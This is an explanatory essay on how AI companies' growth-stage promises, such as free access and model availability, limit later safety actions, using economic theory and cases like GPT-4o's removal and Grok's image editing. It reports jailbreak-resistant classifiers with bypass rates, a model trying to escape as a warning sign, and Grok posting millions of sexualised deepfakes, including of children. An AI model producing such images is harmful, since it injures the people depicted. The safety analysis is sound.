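# Commitments AI companies make during growth that constrain safety later

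## What a commitment is and how it binds a company

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies make promises as they grow. They offer users a free or private service, tell developers that a product will last, take investors' money on certain terms and assure the public that they will be careful. Some of these promises later make it expensive or impossible for a company to deal with a danger in a product that people already use.

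On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for most users. It gave no notice period, as Willison pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would come back for subscribers to the paid Plus plan.

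OpenAI had no contract with those subscribers to keep the model, so something else bound it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a version that took effect some months after the episode, allows the company to discontinue a service if it gives advance notice and refunds whatever the customer has prepaid.

### Commitments, plans, forecasts and policies

A commitment is a statement, contract or act that makes it hard or impossible for a company to change course later. Its wording and the intention behind it matter only insofar as they affect how hard that change would be. A company can therefore make a commitment without noticing, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o. It can also make a solemn public pledge that commits it to very little, because nobody would penalize it for breaking the pledge.

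The business scholar Pankaj Ghemawat built a theory of strategy on a related idea in his 1991 book *Commitment*. Scherer's review gives the book's definition of commitment as "the tendency for a strategy choice to persist over time". Ghemawat thought successful firms pull ahead through persistence, so refusing to commit can also hurt a company. The business school magazine IESE Insight gives the example of Nokia, which lost its dominant position in phones because it did not invest in smartphones early enough.

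Plans, forecasts and revisable policies are easy to mistake for commitments. A plan is what a company means to do. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was making progress toward a version of ChatGPT for adults, a plan it could drop with some embarrassment. A forecast is what a company expects to happen. OpenAI warns developers on its *Deprecations* page, which lists the models it is phasing out, to expect any model it labels "legacy" to be retired eventually. A revisable policy is a rule that a company follows for now but openly keeps the right to rewrite, such as OpenAI's terms of use.

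Altman went from stating a policy to making a commitment within four days. On 8 August he wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support" GPT-4o, which left the company free to decide either way. On 12 August, as Willison recorded, he added that OpenAI would "give plenty of notice" if it ever did remove the model, so a second sudden removal would have broken his word.

In practice, a plan or policy can come to bind a company much as a commitment does. Developers who hear about a plan often enough start building on it, and a policy that a company has left unchanged for years gets harder to revise, even if its terms allow changes.

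### Why the promises come early

A young company has no long record, so it relies on promises to persuade people to sign up, write software, invest or take a job. Keeping a promise is easy at that stage because it usually describes what the company wants to do anyway, and few people would suffer much if the company stopped keeping it.

A commitment becomes a constraint later, when more people depend on the product and the company's interests have shifted. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so a decision about one model could upset a great many people at once. In a February 2024 post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described how a company's interests shift when it attracts users by promising to protect their data, then finds that the data is the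 most convenient material for building its AI products. Safety can create the same conflict for better reasons. For example, a company that promised never to look at users' conversations may find that it has to because some users are planning an attack.

Occasionally a company delays a commitment because it expects the commitment to constrain its safety decisions. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it was not avoiding obligations to investors in general.

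### How companies deliver a model

An AI model is a program that a company trains instead of writing line by line. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier companies, the few that train the most capable models, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

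Consumers get that access through an app such as ChatGPT. Other businesses get it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. In a January 2024 post, FTC staff gave the example of online stores, hotels and banks that buy access to a language model to run customer service chatbots. A hotel guest using one of these chatbots may not know whose model produces the answers, or that they depend on a company the hotel does not control.

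Developers want a model to stay the same once their software works with it, so companies offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions. The snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is GPT-5 as released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI told developers on 11 June 2026 that it would end access to this snapshot six months later, on 11 December. Ending access is usually called retirement. Companies schedule retirements separately for apps and APIs. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, developers could still use it through the API.

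A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must describe how the company assesses a model for catastrophic risk and reduces that risk, as well as its cybersecurity practices and internal governance. The company must review the document every year.

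### Five safety actions

If a test or an incident reveals a danger, the company may need to withdraw, restrict, monitor or change the model, or delay the next one. Each of these safety actions has its own requirements.

- To withdraw a model, the company has to control every running copy, and it has to be able to bear what happens to the people who were using it.
- To restrict a model, by blocking certain uses or certain people, it has to be able to tell uses and users apart and be free to turn some of them away.
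- To monitor a model, it needs technical access to what people are doing with it, and permission to look.
- To change a model, it needs the freedom to alter behaviour that users have got used to and that other companies' software may depend on.
- To delay a release or a training run, it needs money that will last through the wait, and investors and customers who will put up with it.

OpenAI's terms of use for consumers leave it much of this freedom. They let it discontinue services, suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm", use conversations to keep the service safe, and change the service for "security or safety reasons". An agreement with users would not normally cover delay. In August 2025, however, the company had much less freedom than these terms suggest, because contracts are only one of the things that can bind it.

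### Five sources of binding force

Physical irreversibility binds a company most strongly. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the company can't get the copies back no matter how much it spends. Most of what business writers call irreversible is milder. IESE Insight uses the word for investments "too difficult or costly to pull out of", but a desperate enough firm can usually still abandon an investment and take the loss.

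A contract gives a company something to lose by changing course, but the loss can be small. Under OpenAI's services agreement for business customers, the company must notify a customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to choose to terminate, on thirty days' notice. OpenAI can still make the update but risks losing the customer. Consumers can claim even less, because the terms of use limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the customer's last twelve months of payments, whichever is greater. The limit is $240 for someone who has paid for twelve months of the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

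The law can hold a company to statements it never thought of as a contract. In the January 2024 post, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", including in advertising. In an older case, cited in the February post, the agency charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with breaking the law after it rewrote its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. The FTC objects to quiet, retroactive changes like this one. A company can still change its policy, and it faces much less legal risk if it gives conspicuous notice and gets its customers' express consent.

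How strongly the law constrains a company depends on the remedy. In California, a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, more than a million times that penalty. But the FTC has made companies delete whole models built with unlawfully obtained data, which would be a significant loss for a frontier company.

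Enforcers have also begun to examine claims about safety. On 14 October 2026, the FTC demanded marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier company, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Neither action settles how far safety advertising legally binds a company, but both make it riskier for companies to make safety claims they don't intend to honor.

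Reliance is what people have built, paid for or come to expect because they believed a product or promise would last. It can arise without a promise. If a hotel has built its booking assistant around one model snapshot, switching off the snapshot breaks the assistant, even if nobody told the hotel that the snapshot would stay available. The hotel bears the damage first. The AI company then faces complaints and lost business, and its managers will probably also be reluctant to hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

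Reputation covers what outsiders believe about a company and what its own staff believe it stands for. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The text itself therefore gives a signatory little to fear beyond public embarrassment if it breaks its word.

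Staff can be a tougher audience than the public, since they see more and the company needs their work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, the week after OpenAI fired them as safety researchers. They told the company's oversight bodies that its mission had been "central to our lives", and that they had understood open disagreement and work with outside experts to be a normal part of the job. They argued that if people could now be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, their former colleagues would not know what was allowed. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. But a company that recruits people with a mission has told them what to expect, and they will hold it to that even if no contract clause requires it. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had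 signed a petition for pacing AI development, so in this case staff expectations favor caution. A reputation for never letting a customer down works against caution when the safe course is to switch something off.

### Several sources at once

A promise usually binds a company in more than one of these ways. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Developers rely on that promise when they build products. OpenAI would look unreliable if it broke the promise, and in the FTC staff's view a public commitment of this kind can also have legal force. The words about safety are a safety exception, which lets the company depart from its promise when safety requires it. The exception helps with law and reputation, because a company that uses it in good faith has not broken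 its word. It does not help developers who relied on the notice period, because a product like the hotel's booking assistant stops working on the same day either way.

An expectation that nobody wrote down may also bind a company harder than a written clause. OpenAI regularly retires models from its API under its published notice periods. On 23 July 2026 alone, it shut off fifteen models and variants, three months after announcing the shutdowns. But when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had promised nothing about the model, it gave way to users within about a day. The comparison is imperfect, because developers and consumers want different things from a model and many consumers had grown fond of GPT-4o. Still, developers knew the terms on which they would lose a model, while ChatGPT users had been free to assume that GPT-4o would stay.

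An unwritten expectation also has no agreed exceptions. Platformer criticised OpenAI and argued that AI companies should never cut off a model without warning "except in case of risk of catastrophic harm". Other users may have had a wider exception in mind, or none. Days before the launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That is a real danger but well short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI had not told users whether a danger of that size would justify removing the model overnight.

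## When committing early pays and when it costs

One economic theory explains how people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds, and another explains why that freedom is valuable while important facts are still unknown. Both apply to promises made by a fast-growing AI company, which needs strangers to trust it and doesn't yet know what dangers its models will bring.

### What a company gains by binding itself

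In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why fewer options can be better than more. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he just says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

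A promise also binds the person who makes it, but for the other side's benefit. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners would have no protection. A young AI company has the same problem when it asks a hotel chain to build a booking system on its model.

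Schelling added that binding oneself is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He also thought contracts were often weaker than they looked, because the parties could renegotiate them. The seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, but if the buyer had made bets with many people, buying them all off might cost too much. A public promise to millions of users is hard to renegotiate for the same reason.

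Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a more general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but stops being the best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to promise inventors patents to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. But if inventors expect the government to decide afresh after each invention, they have much less reason to invent.

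In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, the policy in period two affects welfare directly and also affects what people do in period one, because they act on what they expect. A government that waits until period two to pick the best available policy ignores the effect on earlier behaviour, which it can no longer change, and gets a worse result than if it had bound itself at the start. The two results are the same only if expectations about the later policy don't change earlier behaviour, or if that change doesn't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be stupid or evil to get the worse result. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that it happens even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interests either.

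When an AI company wants developers to build on a model snapshot, its best plan may be to support the snapshot for two years. A year later, the developers have built their products, and the company would rather use the servers for a newer model. Developers who expect this will build less or use a rival's model, so the company can win more business with a promise that would be expensive to break than with a statement of intent.

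Kydland and Prescott's other example is a government that would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, but would build dams and levees if people did. People rely on this and build houses there, and the government pays for the dams. It would have done better to ban the houses in advance. An AI company that restores a withdrawn model as soon as users protest is in a similar position. After OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, users had some reason to think that protests work, and less reason to prepare for losing a model.

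Even in their classic argument for rules, Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies. They suggested making rules difficult and slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for example by having new tax and monetary rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

### Why growing companies promise so much

A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing suppliers. A business that has tested and adjusted its software for one AI model has to repeat much of that work if it moves to another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how switching costs lead to "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Customers are in effect buying years of service, but their contracts often cover only the present. Companies therefore compete for new customers with low prices and introductory offers, then make the money back once leaving has become expensive.

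Customers who expect this pattern will hesitate to sign up, so the company has to reassure them about its future behaviour. The pressure is stronger if the product becomes more useful as more people adopt it (a network effect), because customers then want to know that it will be widely used for years. Farrell and Klemperer observe that the seller would like to commit to more future sales than it will want to make when the time comes, which is another case of time inconsistency. The seller can make early sales publicly, license a second supplier, or open its technical standard so that competitors will keep prices down. An AI company that publishes a model's weights gives customers a similar assurance.

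A young company could offer money instead, such as a refund if too few others adopt the product. But customers may doubt that it could pay, since the refunds would come due just when the product had failed. That may be one reason young companies more often make promises about their behavior than promises of compensation.

Early customers strongly influence what everyone uses later. Farrell and Klemperer argue that lock-in harms society even if the early choice was the best one given what people knew. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1888 there was some chance of a better layout appearing later, but nobody had a good reason to pay typists to wait for it. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that waiting would have been worthwhile; they argue only that the market never properly tested whether it was. Promises about AI products have a similar weakness, because companies shape them to win over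 today's users, and the people whom a later danger would hurt may not be customers at all.

### What an open option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Fisher (1997) restated the argument in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner chooses between developing and preserving the land in each of two periods. If the planner develops it in the first period, it stays developed. If the planner preserves it, the choice comes up again in the second period, when the benefits of each use are known.

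A planner who waits can pick the better use in every case that might arise, while one who decides now can only pick the use that is better on average. Waiting therefore gives the expected value of the maximum, E[max], and deciding now gives the maximum of the expected values, max E. The difference is the option value, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Planners who account for it will generally allow less development than a comparison of averages would suggest.

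Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applied the idea to companies, using the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm loses a year of sales. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86, and a firm that looked only at the $300 would build too soon. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) expanded this approach into a book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, and Fisher showed that their option value and the environmental one are mathematically the same.

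Committing early is sometimes better than waiting. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. A firm may also have to move quickly if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. AI companies often believe they are in that kind of race, and switching costs and network effects partly support that belief. Waiting is also pointless if the firm will learn nothing in the meantime, so the OECD makes the chance of gathering new information a condition for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

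### A promise in numbers

An invented example can combine the two theories. A company is deciding whether to promise customers that a model will stay available. The promise would bring in business worth B = 100. With probability p = 0.05, a danger appears that will do harm of L = 1,000 unless the company withdraws the model. Withdrawing it would break the promise and cost the company K = 200 in refunds, lost customers and lost trust. Assume for now that the company notices the danger in time and would bear all the harm itself.

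The expected cost of the promise is pK = 10 if the company always acts on the danger, and pL = 50 if the promise can't be undone. The company gains from either promise, but it gains 40 more from one it can break. If the danger were four times as likely, the irreversible promise would no longer be worth making.

| Chance of danger | Expected cost if breakable | Net gain if breakable | Expected cost if irreversible | Net gain if irreversible |
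|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 200 | −100 |

The irreversible promise is worth making until the chance of danger reaches B/L, or 10 percent, and the breakable one until it reaches B/K, or 50 percent. A company that can break its promise can therefore badly underestimate the danger and still gain from making it. It has much less room for error with an irreversible act like publishing a model's weights.

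### When other people bear the harm

Companies rarely pay for all the harm their products do. Some victims never sue, and others can't show what caused their loss. Contracts also limit claims. OpenAI, for example, caps its liability to consumers.

Suppose the company in the example bears only a tenth of the harm. If the danger appears, leaving the model in place costs the company 100 and withdrawing it costs 200. The promise therefore prevents withdrawal, even though the company could break it. Society loses 1,000, which withdrawal would have avoided at a cost of 200.

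With these numbers, the company withdraws the model only if it bears more than a fifth of the harm. Below that share, a promise the company can break does as much damage as an irreversible one, because the company never breaks it. The option to reverse a commitment therefore benefits the public only if whoever holds it has a reason to use it.

The gap between private and social cost also affects which promises a company makes. If the chance of danger is 20 percent, the company expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 and gain 100, so it makes the promise. The expected loss to society is 200. Even if the company's entire gain of 100 also benefits society, with none of it taken from rivals, the promise does more harm than good on average.

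A fine of more than 100 for leaving the dangerous model in place would change the company's decision. So would anything that brought the cost of breaking the promise below 100, such as a safety exception that customers had accepted from the start.

### The same example turned round

The cost of breaking a promise can also work in favour of safety. Suppose the company could spend 20 on safety work that removes the original 5 percent danger in advance. The work would prevent 50 of expected harm, but the company skips it because it bears only a tenth of that harm and would save itself only 5.

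Now suppose the company has publicly pledged to do the work and would lose 30 by breaking the pledge. Compared with skipping the work without having pledged, doing it leaves the company 15 worse off, while breaking the pledge leaves it 30 worse off. The company therefore does the work, and society avoids 50 of expected harm for 20. The company would have agreed to this only if the pledge brought it at least 15 in other benefits, such as customers' trust or easier recruitment.

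The same pledge is wasteful if the work turns out to protect nobody, because the company will still spend 20 on it to avoid the penalty of 30 for breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on Anthropic's safety framework, has raised a similar concern about rigid pledges.

A weaker pledge could avoid the waste if breaking it cost between 15 and 20, but nobody can set reputational damage that precisely. At 18, for example, the company would still do useful work, at a net cost of 15, and would drop useless work that cost 20. The range is only as wide as the company's own stake in the work, so it is narrowest where other people bear nearly all of the harm. If breaking the pledge costs less than 15, the company can take credit for the pledge and skip the work even when the work is useful.

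Public pledges still have advantages. On AI Lab Watch, a site where he tracked AI companies' safety practices, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company that identifies a good action should usually announce it and show that it is carrying it out. The announcement draws attention to the action, makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and may lead other companies to do the same. In the example, the 30 is what makes the company follow through, and the credit could make the pledge worth offering. These are one observer's brief recommendations, without data on how often announcements have changed what companies do.

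AI Lab Watch also urged companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments, and to tie many of their commitments to warning signs. For example, it wanted them to commit to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape. A company gives up little by making a pledge like this if the warning sign never appears. If the sign does appear, the pledged action is much more likely to be useful than one the company chose years earlier without evidence.

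### What the numbers leave out

Nobody can look up the probability that a new kind of AI model will turn out to be dangerous, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below each break-even point. If its experts' estimates range from 2 to 20 percent, the breakable promise pays throughout that range, while the irreversible one could earn the company 80 or lose it 100. That uncertainty is a good reason to delay an irreversible promise if better evidence is on its way.

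Theory is less useful when people are still learning how bad the damage could be as well as how likely it is. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) called finding rules for that situation a challenge for the theory of risk. Governments had already adopted treaties containing the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason for a company not to wait for proof of danger, but it doesn't specify how much money or business to give up.

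The example also assumes that the company discovers every danger in time. If the company bears all the harm but catches only half of the dangers before they do damage, the expected cost of the breakable promise rises from 10 to 30, which removes half the benefit of being able to break it. A promise that limits monitoring can therefore make other promises more dangerous, even if the company remains free to break them.

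Promises also change what rivals do. If every company promises unlimited access, the promise no longer wins customers from anyone, but breaking it would still hurt each company. Safety pledges can spread as well. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared elements. The companies may have copied one another, or governments and customers could have pushed them all towards similar policies.

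AI Lab Watch recommended that when a safety measure is expensive and achieves little unless everyone adopts it, a company should commit to it on condition that all the other frontier companies do too. The company should also explain what assurance it would accept. Schelling suggested making such bargains less risky by dividing them into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, but if they take turns making many small payments, neither risks more than one payment. AI companies could likewise introduce such a safeguard in stages, although they would need a way to check that the others had done their part.

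Finally, breaking one promise can damage trust in all the others. Suppose the company has made five promises worth 100 each, and breaking one destroys a quarter of the value of the other four, or another 100. The company then loses 300 by breaking the promise, instead of 200, so it withdraws the dangerous model only if it bears more than 30 percent of the harm, instead of 20 percent. A company that keeps adding promises as it grows may make each of them harder to break, including the ones it ought to break. The same effect strengthens its safety pledges, as long as it still has a reputation to lose.

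Schelling noticed that people who back down from a commitment need an excuse the other side will accept, or nobody will believe their next commitment. A company that includes a safety exception in its promise has that excuse in advance. But Schelling also warned, in discussing threats, that a visible loophole makes a commitment less credible. Customers may trust a promise less if they think the company will call any inconvenience a safety problem.

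## Free and unlimited access

Most chatbot users never negotiate with the company that runs the service, but they get used to what a free account offers and expect it to continue. A restriction that would have gone unnoticed on the first day can then cause an outcry a year later.

### How a free offer becomes an entitlement

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reported telephone surveys of Toronto and Vancouver residents about what firms may fairly do. In one question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82 percent called the increase unfair.

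The researchers explained such answers with the idea of a reference transaction, a past deal that people treat as normal. Customers feel entitled to its terms and accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The latest price becomes the reference unless it was "explicitly temporary". People only have to be used to the old terms, even if they never thought them just.

People also object more to a loss than to the end of a bonus, even when both cost them the same amount. When a car dealer facing a shortage started charging $200 above list price, 71 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the dealer instead ended a $200 discount from list price, 42 percent did.

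When an AI company launches a free service with no end date, users' reference point becomes a free service with no identity check and all the features it had at launch. If the company later charges for the service, requires identification or removes a feature, the change will look like the dealer's surcharge. If it had launched image editing as a three-month trial, ending the trial would look more like the withdrawn discount.

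People often still accept a price increase that covers a firm's higher costs. In the surveys, 79 percent accepted a grocer passing on a rise in the wholesale price of lettuce, and 75 percent accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant would have to move out. Users may likewise accept a limit that protects a company from the cost of abuse, and resent the same limit if it looks like a way to sell subscriptions. This is an extrapolation, because Kahneman and colleagues asked about prices, rents and wages, not safety.

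### Checks and limits

Free accounts are popular partly because signing up requires so little. But this also means the company often doesn't know who its users are, and someone it bans can come back under another email address. An identity check would help, but it would slow down every new user and exclude people who lack the right document or don't want to share it.

Age checks have the same drawback, and a company that avoids them can't treat teenagers differently from adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested xAI's chatbot Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17. Grok's website did not check ages, and its mobile app accepted whatever age the user typed in.

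Usage limits slow large-scale misuse of a model, but they also annoy its heaviest legitimate users, who are often the most enthusiastic. A company that has advertised "unlimited" use can't set any cap without breaking its promise, whereas one that offered only "free" use can lower the allowance. A cap on each account does little if one person can open fifty accounts, so usage limits work much better alongside identity checks, which free services tend to avoid.

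### What it costs to screen everyone

Screening requests for dangerous content is less visible to users, but the company has to pay for the extra computing. Suppose a company has 800 million free users who each cost it $0.50 a month in computing, or $400 million in total. A screening step that increases computing by 20 percent would cost another $80 million a month, or nearly $1 billion a year. One that increases it by 1 percent would cost $4 million a month.

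That is ten cents per user each month, compared with half a cent. A $20 monthly subscription easily covers either amount, but free users pay nothing, so the company will be tempted to screen only its paying customers. That would make the free plan the obvious choice for attackers.

Anthropic has published figures close to both of these invented ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a pair of smaller AI models that check what users send to the main model and what it writes back. They trained these classifiers to recognise requests for help with chemical weapons, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In automated tests, the main model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the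 share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system both cheaper and harder to bypass. They first had one classifier read each answer together with the question, because an answer about "food flavorings" may look harmless unless the classifier can see that the user has defined the phrase as code for chemical reagents. This change more than halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses, but it raised the cost of screening by half.

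They then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs much more. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

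| System | Cost of screening (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

If the first system added about 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, 3.5 percent of that overhead is roughly 0.8 percent of the running cost. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports roughly 1 percent when the system guards Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger models. The percentage would probably be higher for a company that serves free users with a small, cheap model, because the second-stage classifier doesn't shrink along with the model it guards.

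The new system also flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic in a month-long trial. If 800 million people each send one message a day, a refusal rate of 0.38 percent means about 3 million refusals daily, and 0.05 percent means 400,000. Most of those users will have asked for nothing dangerous, so the lower rate gives far fewer people a reason to complain.

The cost of screening a huge free plan may therefore fall, but the company could still have a difficult year while its engineers develop cheaper safeguards. If a new danger appears when the only working safeguard raises costs by 20 percent, the company has to pay, cut back free use or leave some users unscreened. Anthropic's classifiers also cover only a narrow group of weapons-related topics, and screening for other dangers may cost more.

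### Image editing on Grok

Grok is built into the social network X, which Musk also owns. Grok's tools for making and editing images were at first free on X with daily limits, according to The Edge Singapore. Anyone could reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in public. The practice dates to the summer of 2025, according to Common Sense Media, and became a craze around the new year.

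Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that these appeared over nine days, which works out at over 8,000 an hour.

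The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made gives about 3 million sexualised images. The group's count is higher partly because it included men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* estimates that 23,000 of them showed children, over 11 days.

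On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling people on X that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", but free users lost only some of their access. They could no longer get images by tagging Grok in a reply. Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026) cited The Verge's finding that the editing tools elsewhere on X still worked for everyone. TechSpot (2026) noted that non-subscribers could also still make images in the separate Grok app, which doesn't publish them.

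A second round of measures followed on 14 January. This time X said it would stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Common Sense Media tested Grok again the next day with a free account and found it "still relatively easy" to produce revealing deepfakes.

Requiring payment had some effect. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes from Grok after 9 January. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, said the change might slightly reduce the number of deepfakes and make offenders easier to trace, but called it "the monetisation of abuse". It added that conviction rates for this kind of offence are very low, so tracing offenders often doesn't lead to a conviction.

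Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that a card number helps only after the image exists and doesn't change what the model will generate. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already paid and verified. A paywall may deter bored users, but a determined abuser can get past it by buying a subscription, which costs $8 according to *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* (Belanger, 2026).

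The paywall also made X appear to profit from the problem. St. Clair called it "a money grab", and the British prime minister's spokesperson said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The people Kahneman and colleagues surveyed disliked firms that gained by imposing a loss on others, and X's gain was obvious. X could have avoided that objection by switching the feature off for everyone, including subscribers.

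Regulators moved quickly. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, authorities in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October.

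Around 20 March, users reported that free access to Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and videos, had almost disappeared. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* collected their complaints. One user wrote that the free six-second videos "were the best part" and had gone "with zero notice". Another asked for three to five free videos a day. Paying subscribers said their quotas had fallen too, some by as much as 80 percent.

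xAI made no official statement. Grok's own replies blamed glitches and high demand, while some users suspected that deepfakes and lawsuits were the real reason. CTech's account rests on users' posts, so it can't settle whether this was a safety measure, a way to save money or a fault. If it was a safety measure, xAI wasted the one explanation that might have made people more willing to accept it.

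The users' anger doesn't seem to have stopped xAI from doing anything. Free access is a fairly weak commitment because a company can withdraw it within a day. In January, xAI left free routes open while governments were threatening it, and none of these reports establishes whether it did so to keep its users, out of carelessness, or because it didn't think the danger was serious enough.

### GitLab and Heroku

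Software companies had faced a milder version of the problem a few years earlier. GitLab hosts software projects and gives developers free computing time to test their code. In the first half of 2021, people began using that time to mine cryptocurrency, which raised GitLab's costs and slowed the service for everyone else.

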